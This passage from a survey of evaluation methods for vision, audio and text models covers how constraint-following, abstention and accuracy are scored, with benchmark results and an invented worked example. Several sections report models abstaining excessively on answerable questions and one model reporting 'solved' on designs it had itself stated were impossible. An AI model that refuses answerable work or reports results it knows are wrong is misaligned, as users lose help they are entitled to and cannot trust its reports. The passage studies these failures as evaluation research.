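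Separate averages for constraint-following and accuracy also don't show how often the same reply achieves both. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, therefore add a joint score, which counts a reply's accuracy only if the reply follows the constraint. They put the constraints in the system message, where a developer gives instructions before the user's message. When the user's request was compatible with those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the constraint 79.4% of the time and scored 52.4% for accuracy, but its joint score was 42.9%. With a default system message, its accuracy on the underlying questions was 83.1%. Adding constraints can therefore make a model look much worse at understanding images, so researchers measuring recognition should also run the prompts without them.

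### One photograph and three replies

Suppose a photograph shows a black cat asleep on a red sofa in the sun. The prompt asks for a description that meets four constraints: one sentence, at most 20 words, only lower-case letters, and the word "sofa".

| | Reply | Demands met |
|---|---|---|
| A | "a brown dog is asleep on the sofa. it looks comfortable." | 3 of 4 |
| B | "A black cat is sleeping on the red couch. Sunlight falls across its back." | 1 of 4 |
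| C | "i'm sorry, but i can't see a sofa or any image here." | 4 of 4 |

A merged scheme like MIA-Bench's might give 4 points for the description and 1.5 for each demand. Suppose reply A earns 1 point for its description because it gets the sofa and the sleeping right but the animal wrong.

| Reply | Merged score | Accuracy | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 | 25 | 75 |
| B | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | 100 | 25 |
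| C | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 | 100 |

Replies A and B get the same merged score, although one mainly misdescribes the photograph and the other mainly ignores the demands. Separate scores show this difference. But reply C, which describes nothing, has the highest merged score and a perfect score for following instructions.

The evaluator therefore has to identify refusals and other abstentions before scoring the constraints. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Video-IFBench*, build a similar step into their formula for about 1,500 prompts on videos:

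score = average of *t* × (constraints met / constraints in the prompt),

where *t* is 1 if the reply addresses every required task and 0 otherwise. Replies A and B would keep their 75 and 25, and reply C would get 0. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 76.5%. It addressed every task and met every constraint on only 54.5% of the prompts, so partial credit makes a large difference.

Multiplying by *t* removes the reward for refusing, but it also gives different failures the same score. Some prompts contain conditions, and the model has to work out from the video which instruction applies. If it misreads the video and follows the wrong instruction, *t* is 0, just as for a refusal. GPT-5.4 scored 72.8% on single-task prompts and 12.1% on prompts with nested conditions. Reporting refusals separately would show whether they contributed to that drop.

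### Tests with speech and other sounds

Some speech benchmarks use constraints unrelated to the recording. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) adds demands such as "format your entire response in capital letters only" to ordinary transcription requests. An incorrect transcript still passes this check if it is all in capitals. Programs check most of the constraints, and GPT-4o checks whether a model reasons step by step when told to.

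They compare each speech model with the text-only model it was built on. The text-only model receives a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion.

| Speech model | Constraints followed | Text-only model | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 89.23% | Llama 3 8B | 92.53% |
| DiVA | 76.13% | Llama 3 8B | 92.53% |
| SALMONN | 36.89% | Vicuna 13B | 74.07% |
| LTU-AS | 29.19% | Vicuna 7B | 64.73% |

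Lu and colleagues attribute the gaps to forgetting during speech training. Differences in the input given to the two kinds of model could explain some of the gap, but a further test supports their view. When they reduced the strength of SALMONN's speech training to an eighth of its usual setting, it followed 68.06% of the constraints, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's gender fell from 72.5% to 1.5%. A model's constraint score can therefore improve greatly while the model becomes much worse at the task.

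*IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores form and content separately on 280 items with speech, music or environmental sounds. The table shows results for the 50 items that require a format such as JSON.

| Model | Right format | Right content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 92% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 64% | 58% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 88% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22% | 46% | 8% |

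If format and content were unrelated, GPT-4o Audio would get both right on about 0.92 × 0.70 = 64% of the items, close to the actual 66%. For Qwen2-Audio, the expected figure is 10% and the actual figure is 8%. For these models, then, a correctly formatted reply is weak evidence that the model understood the recording. Another test of audio models, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), likewise found that high format compliance didn't imply high task performance.

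Models can also meet constraints by accident. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) puts the constraint in Spanish audio, so a model has to hear it to follow it. Three text-only models that received no audio still passed 31% or 32% of these 100 items. In 18 of the items, the constraint is to avoid a word, such as *muy* ("very"), which a reply can easily do by chance. López and colleagues also note that some items can be solved from the written part of the prompt.

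Their results table gives a random baseline of 0% for these items, but the text-only scores are a more useful comparison. Audio Flamingo 3 passed 32%, so it shows no sign of having benefited from hearing the instructions. Qwen3-Omni passed 88%, compared with 79% for a trained human annotator.

### Constraint scores compared with abstention rates

Constraint scores cover open-ended prompts, for which LLaSO-Eval reports no abstention rate. They also give partial credit. A constraint score can show that a reply met three of four demands, whereas an abstention rate counts a reply that misses one small demand as either fully compliant or a failure.

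The main drawback is that a program can't check demands such as a humorous tone, so someone has to choose and validate a judge model, and the choice affects the scores. When Qian and colleagues replaced one version of GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini as the judge, GPT-4o's own score fell from 90.97 to 81.36. Only two of the eight models, which were closely matched, swapped places in the ranking. *ComplexIF* (2026), a text-only benchmark, found shifts of 5 to 9 points between judges, again with a stable ranking. Comparing models under one judge is therefore safer than comparing scores from different papers.

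*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only constraints that a program can check. Its 1,279 test items average three constraints each. But most of these checks concern form, so a correctly formatted reply that describes the wrong thing can still score well.

The demands can also be rather artificial. One of Xiao and colleagues' Chinese prompts asks for a humorous social media caption about a busy supermarket, in exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. Many people might want such a caption, but few would care about the exact number of sentences or characters. By contrast, a label list is often a real requirement, because another program has to read the answer.

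Training on invented demands may also improve a score without making a model much better at following other instructions. Xiao and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 78.73% to 89.31% on their own test, but only from 58.68% to 61.73% on MM-IFEval, an earlier image benchmark. In text-only experiments, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that adding a test's own constraint types to the training data helped much more on that test than on one with unfamiliar types.

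### Does following a format predict choosing a listed label?

If models used the same ability to follow explicit constraints and to answer from a label list, a constraint score could replace a test with a label list. No study from 2026 appears to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their first level of constraint concerns content, and their example is a demand to answer "Yes" or "No", which is a short label list. The table shows each model's instruction-following scores averaged over the five task levels.

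| Model | Content, such as "Yes" or "No" | Format, such as JSON | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.1 | 89.7 | 65.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.5 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |

The format scores give a fair idea of which models do well on content, shown in the first column, but the length scores don't. Gemini scored best on content but only third on length, because it often wrote too much. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four models scored by a judge. The content level may also include demands other than label lists.

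Other comparisons suggest that one model can follow constraints better than another but be worse at keeping its answers within a given list. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B did better than InternVL3.5-8B on all four constraint tests they used. But in Kisel and colleagues' test with 1,000 class names, Qwen3-VL answered outside the list far more often than InternVL3.5. The number of images per request explains only part of that gap, and the two studies may also have used different versions of the models.

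Qwen2-Audio shows a similar contrast. Its high accuracy on most of LLaSO-Eval's gender datasets means it nearly always chose a listed label there. But in Lu and colleagues' test, it never produced valid JSON when told to, and it put its reply in quotation marks only 24.46% of the time.

A model can follow a format instruction in one prompt and break the same instruction in another. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) asked 13 small vision-language models to judge answers about charts and give their verdicts in JSON. Many of the models that kept to the format in the main tests broke it in another test, where they had to say which of two answers had followed its instructions.

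*ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the design closest to a direct test. It gave the same audio models prompts that required one word from a list, such as "Male" or "Female", and prompts that required a prefix, a certain case or JSON. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most variations but failed when the prompt required JSON. However, the paper reports compliance mainly as averages across several tasks, including transcription and translation, so the results don't show how well one kind of compliance predicts the other.

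A researcher could test this directly by giving many models the same recordings with both kinds of prompt. After excluding refusals and failed requests from both sets of replies, the researcher could check whether the models with the highest constraint scores also had the lowest invalid-reply rates.

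## Comparing closed-set and open-ended versions of the same question

A list of permitted answers can affect whether a model answers, as well as how it words the answer. An evaluator can measure this by asking each question twice, with and without the list. Kisel and colleagues made this comparison for accuracy, using their ImageNet class names, but it is harder to do correctly for abstention.

### Unanswerable questions with and without options

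Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, wrote 1,500 questions about 300 images. The images show impossible scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures. One question asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The researchers consider every question unanswerable and gave each one four wrong options.

Both versions of the prompt asked for an option number and a one-line justification, and told the model to return 5 if its answer matched one of several examples of uncertainty, such as "It is not known." The table shows how often each model abstained this way, first with the four options and then without them.

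| Model | Existing figures | Animal and object hybrids | Impossible scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% to 89.2% | 73.8% to 93.0% | 48.4% to 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% to 79.2% | 33.6% to 81.4% | 25.8% to 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.2% to 61.0% | 29.0% to 69.6% | 29.2% to 46.6% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.0% to 95.4% | 3.0% to 97.2% | 4.0% to 98.0% |

The four models tested, all now old, abstained more often in every category when they were given no answer options. Saadat and colleagues conclude that answer options make models more likely to answer, and that models recognise unanswerable questions better without them.

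Some replies counted as answers were similar to abstentions. Saadat and colleagues list "The premise of the question is nonsensical" among the justifications models gave for answering. A reader might well call that an abstention, but the count depends on whether the model returned a 5.

### A prompt with only one number to write

The version without options has a flaw that could produce the same result. It still includes the instruction to "just write the option number", although it lists no options and the only number it gives is 5. A model that follows this prompt literally can only write 5, even if it could otherwise answer the question correctly.

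Saadat and colleagues also ran this prompt on 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs. If models returned 5 because they recognised unanswerable questions, they should have returned it much less often on these questions.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 96.7% | 97.2% | −0.5 points |
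| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

LLaVA had the highest abstention rate of the four models and could not tell the two kinds of question apart. Saadat and colleagues suggest that it misunderstood the task, but a literal reading of the prompt would produce the same replies. When given options, LLaVA nearly always chose option 1. It may have written one number almost every time in each version, in which case its jump from 0% to 95% does not show that it recognised unanswerable questions.

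The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit the researchers' conclusion better. With options, it abstained on about 24% of the unanswerable questions, so the gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions could have been at most about 24 points. Without options, the gap was 45 points. Removing the options therefore seems to have helped Gemini distinguish the two kinds of question, despite the flawed prompt.

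That inference assumes the two sets of questions are otherwise comparable, and they aren't. The answerable questions come with ordinary photographs, while many of the unanswerable ones come with odd computer-generated images. Gemini could have separated the two sets partly by how strange the images looked.

### Three question formats

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions about images. Its main scores for unanswerable questions average a model's refusal rate (how often it correctly abstained) and the quality of its explanation. The table uses only the refusal rates, averaged over the 18 models.

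| Why the question is unanswerable | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image or the wording is ambiguous | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| The question assumes something false | 40% | 17% | 55% |
| Positions or physical relations are uncertain | 15% | 52% | 17% |
| Symbols or logical clues are unclear | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Background knowledge is missing | 36% | 24% | 41% |
| All five kinds | 28% | 29% | 36% |

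The overall averages agree with the *VisionTrap* result, although the difference is much smaller. Thirteen of the 18 models abstained more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Claude Opus 4.6's abstention rate rose from 7% with options to 24% without, but Qwen3-VL-30B's fell from 38% to 28%.

The averages also hide that the format with more abstentions changed with the kind of question. Models abstained more than three times as often on open-ended questions as on multiple-choice ones when the question contained a false assumption, but only a third as often when it was about positions and physical relations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the listed answers help models notice spatial uncertainty. The multiple-choice questions about space may also have been more obviously unanswerable, since the researchers appear to have written different questions for each format.

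In another test, Zhu and colleagues tried to make questions from existing benchmarks unanswerable by pairing them with the wrong images. Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 2% of the yes-or-no questions, 66% of the multiple-choice ones and 79% of the open-ended ones. But a yes-or-no question can remain answerable with the wrong image. If it asks whether there is a dog in the picture and the picture shows an empty beach, "no" is a good answer. The questions for each format also came from a different benchmark, so format may not explain all of the difference.

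To interpret these rates, we would need to know how often the models abstained on answerable questions in each format. The benchmark includes such questions but reports accuracy on them, which doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers. On answerable questions with a misleading premise, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 82% of the time in the yes-or-no format, 62% with multiple choice and 22% with open-ended questions. Excessive caution could explain that drop, but so could ordinary mistakes or having no options to guess from.

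A high abstention rate may not depend on the image. Gemma 4 26B abstained most often on the open-ended questions, at 66%. When the researchers sent questions with no image, it abstained on 92%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 4%. Abstaining is the right response when the image is missing, but when Gemma does receive an image, it may still abstain because of the question's wording or a general tendency to abstain.

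### When the format changes the task

Changing the format can also change what the model has to do. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked language models text-only questions about past stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models had to generate the figure in one version and verify a proposed figure in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT-5.4 models refused to generate some answers, especially where they tended to be wrong, but no model refused to verify one.

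GPT-5.4 Nano's results show that a model that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily accurate. When asked to generate figures, it got none right and refused most requests for the less widely reported ones, which seems sensible. When asked to verify them, it stopped refusing but was right only 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Davidson and colleagues used a judge model to record refusals to generate an answer but scored verification by comparing true-or-false values. The comparison would be better if the same judge read both sets of replies, because a verification reply can include doubts before its final "true".

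A narrower question can also make a model object more often. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave models text-only engineering problems, half of them physically impossible, such as a beam carrying a load well beyond the point of collapse. Under a full-answer prompt, models had to give several quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Under a shorter prompt, they had to say only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed.

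Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when it gave full answers. When asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 possible ones. In 10 of the 21 mistaken full answers, the model stated that the design exceeded its limit but still reported "solved".

The two studies seem to disagree, but they ask different kinds of yes-or-no questions. A model can answer "no" to indicate that a beam is impossible, but neither "true" nor "false" lets it indicate that it doesn't know a basketball score.

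In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) made a similar comparison with photographs. Half of their 300 questions were unanswerable, for instance because the object was too small or partly hidden. They asked the model each question directly, then asked it to judge whether the question was answerable.

| Models and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
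|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, asked directly | 11.4% | 0% |
| Eight open models, asked to judge | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, asked directly | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models, asked to judge | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Here the questions and images stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused the change. The models became more cautious but also got better at separating the two kinds of question. For the closed models, *d*′ calculated from the group averages rose from about 1.1 to 2.1.

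He and Chen argue that the models already had the relevant information when asked directly. A simple score based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal activity just before it answered ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 90% of the time. A low abstention rate on direct questions is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't tell which ones were unanswerable, though the result doesn't show that the model used the information.

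### Eight cells with invented counts

A fair test of how listing answers affects a model's responses has to vary three things separately: whether the prompt lists answers, whether it offers an abstention reply, and whether the question is answerable. Saadat and colleagues tested three of the eight possible combinations, because both of their prompts offered an abstention reply and they used answerable questions only with the prompt that listed no answers.

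Suppose a researcher has 100 clear recordings of speakers and makes a copy of each in which noise drowns out the voice. The question is always "How does the speaker feel?" The prompt either lists four emotions or leaves the answer open, and it may or may not say that the model can reply "unknown". The same judge model labels every reply as an answer or an abstention. These abstention counts are invented.

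| Prompt | Noisy copies | Clear recordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, no abstention reply offered | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 8 points |
| List, abstention reply offered | 40 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 34 points |
| No list, no abstention reply offered | 30 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 26 points |
| No list, abstention reply offered | 70 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 42 points |

When the abstention reply was offered, removing the list raised abstentions from 40 to 70 on the noisy copies and from 6 to 28 on the clear recordings. Most of the rise on the noisy copies was therefore a general increase in abstention. A researcher who tested only the noisy copies could mistake the whole rise for a large improvement in noticing bad recordings.

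Each effect requires a different comparison.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the list, with no abstention reply offered | Noisy copies, with and without the list | 10 to 30 |
| Offering an abstention reply when there is a list | Noisy copies, with and without the reply | 10 to 40 |
| False abstentions from removing the list | Clear recordings, reply offered, with and without the list | 6 to 28 |
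| Telling the recordings apart, reply offered | Noisy copies minus clear recordings, with and without the list | 34 to 42 points |

Whether the last result counts as a modest improvement depends on the measure. When the prompt offers the abstention reply, removing the list widens the gap in percentage points, partly because the model abstains more overall, but lowers *d*′ from 1.30 to 1.11. Without the abstention reply, removing the list raises *d*′ from 0.77 to 1.23. In this invented test, then, removing the list helps the model tell the recordings apart only if the prompt doesn't also offer "unknown".

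The researcher should also record accuracy on the clear recordings, because a false abstention lowers accuracy only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. In the text-only study *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), one small model chose an added "Cannot be determined" option on 11.4% of answerable science questions with no loss of accuracy, while another chose it on 86.5% and its accuracy fell by 49 points.

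### Paired differences and their intervals

Since every recording appears with every prompt, the researcher can count the replies that switch. Suppose that removing the list, with the abstention reply offered, turns *b* answers into abstentions and *c* abstentions into answers. For *n* recordings, a simple 95% interval for the change in the abstention rate is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

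If 34 noisy copies switch from an answer to an abstention and 4 switch the other way, the abstention rate rises by 30 points, with an interval from 19 to 41. If 24 clear recordings switch to an abstention and 2 switch to an answer, the rate rises by 22 points, with an interval from 13 to 31. Both intervals exclude zero, so the list affects both rates.

The change in the gap between noisy and clear recordings, 30 − 22 = 8 points, is much less certain. If the switches on the two kinds of recording are unrelated, the interval runs from about −6 to 22. A test with 100 recordings could therefore show convincingly that a list reduces abstention without showing whether it makes the model worse at telling good recordings from bad ones. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many recordings.

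### Keeping everything else the same

To compare the two versions, the question has to be unanswerable because of the recording, not because of the answer list. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) makes questions unanswerable by deleting the right answer from the list, as MM-UPD does. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but not for open-ended ones, which have no list. If a speaker sounds bored and boredom isn't among the four emotions listed, the closed-set question has no right answer, but the open-ended one can still be answered correctly.

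How often models abstain also depends on the wrong options they are given. In the same study, two models abstained almost perfectly when all the options came from unrelated domains, but only 20.0% and 11.33% of the time in a harder test that gave them the class names. *VisionTrap* could therefore have found a smaller effect with less tempting options.

A model may also be able to guess from the text alone which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen trained a small classifier on the questions and options from MM-UPD, without the images, and it identified the unanswerable ones with 90.17% accuracy. On their own benchmark, which they had filtered to prevent this, the same kind of classifier scored 48.22%, about chance. Using noisy copies of the same recordings avoids the problem because the wording doesn't change.

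If the abstention reply appears in the list, its position should vary. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving "unknown" among three positions switched 7.8% of the items between abstention and an answer. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the overall abstention rate hardly changed, but they would add noise to a paired comparison.

Using one judge for all eight cells requires a rule that suits both closed-set and open-ended prompts. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, counts "neither" as an abstention when a question offers two choices, and counts a hedged guess as an answer. Searching for a code such as 5 would miss many abstentions. When Saadat and colleagues tested PaliGemma on 500 questions with options, its justifications included 245 copies of a sentence saying it wasn't trained to answer and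 138 copies of "The answer is uncertain."

Missing replies may also be more common in one condition than another. GPT-4o returned nothing for 39 of the 1,500 *VisionTrap* questions with answer options. Counting them all as abstentions would raise its abstention rate by 2.6 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between the two prompts.

The prompts should also differ in only one respect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when a user insisted on a claim, one model's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points, with an interval from 36.0 to 46.3. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so despite the narrow interval, either the pressure or the request could have caused the rise. Similarly, a prompt without a list of options should ask for an answer in words, not an option number.

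Finally, the researcher should run all the conditions at about the same time. In one of Yang and Wang's experiments, Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible designs, but a day later it rejected none of them with the same beams and prompt. Yang and Wang therefore based their conclusions about format on prompts they had run together.
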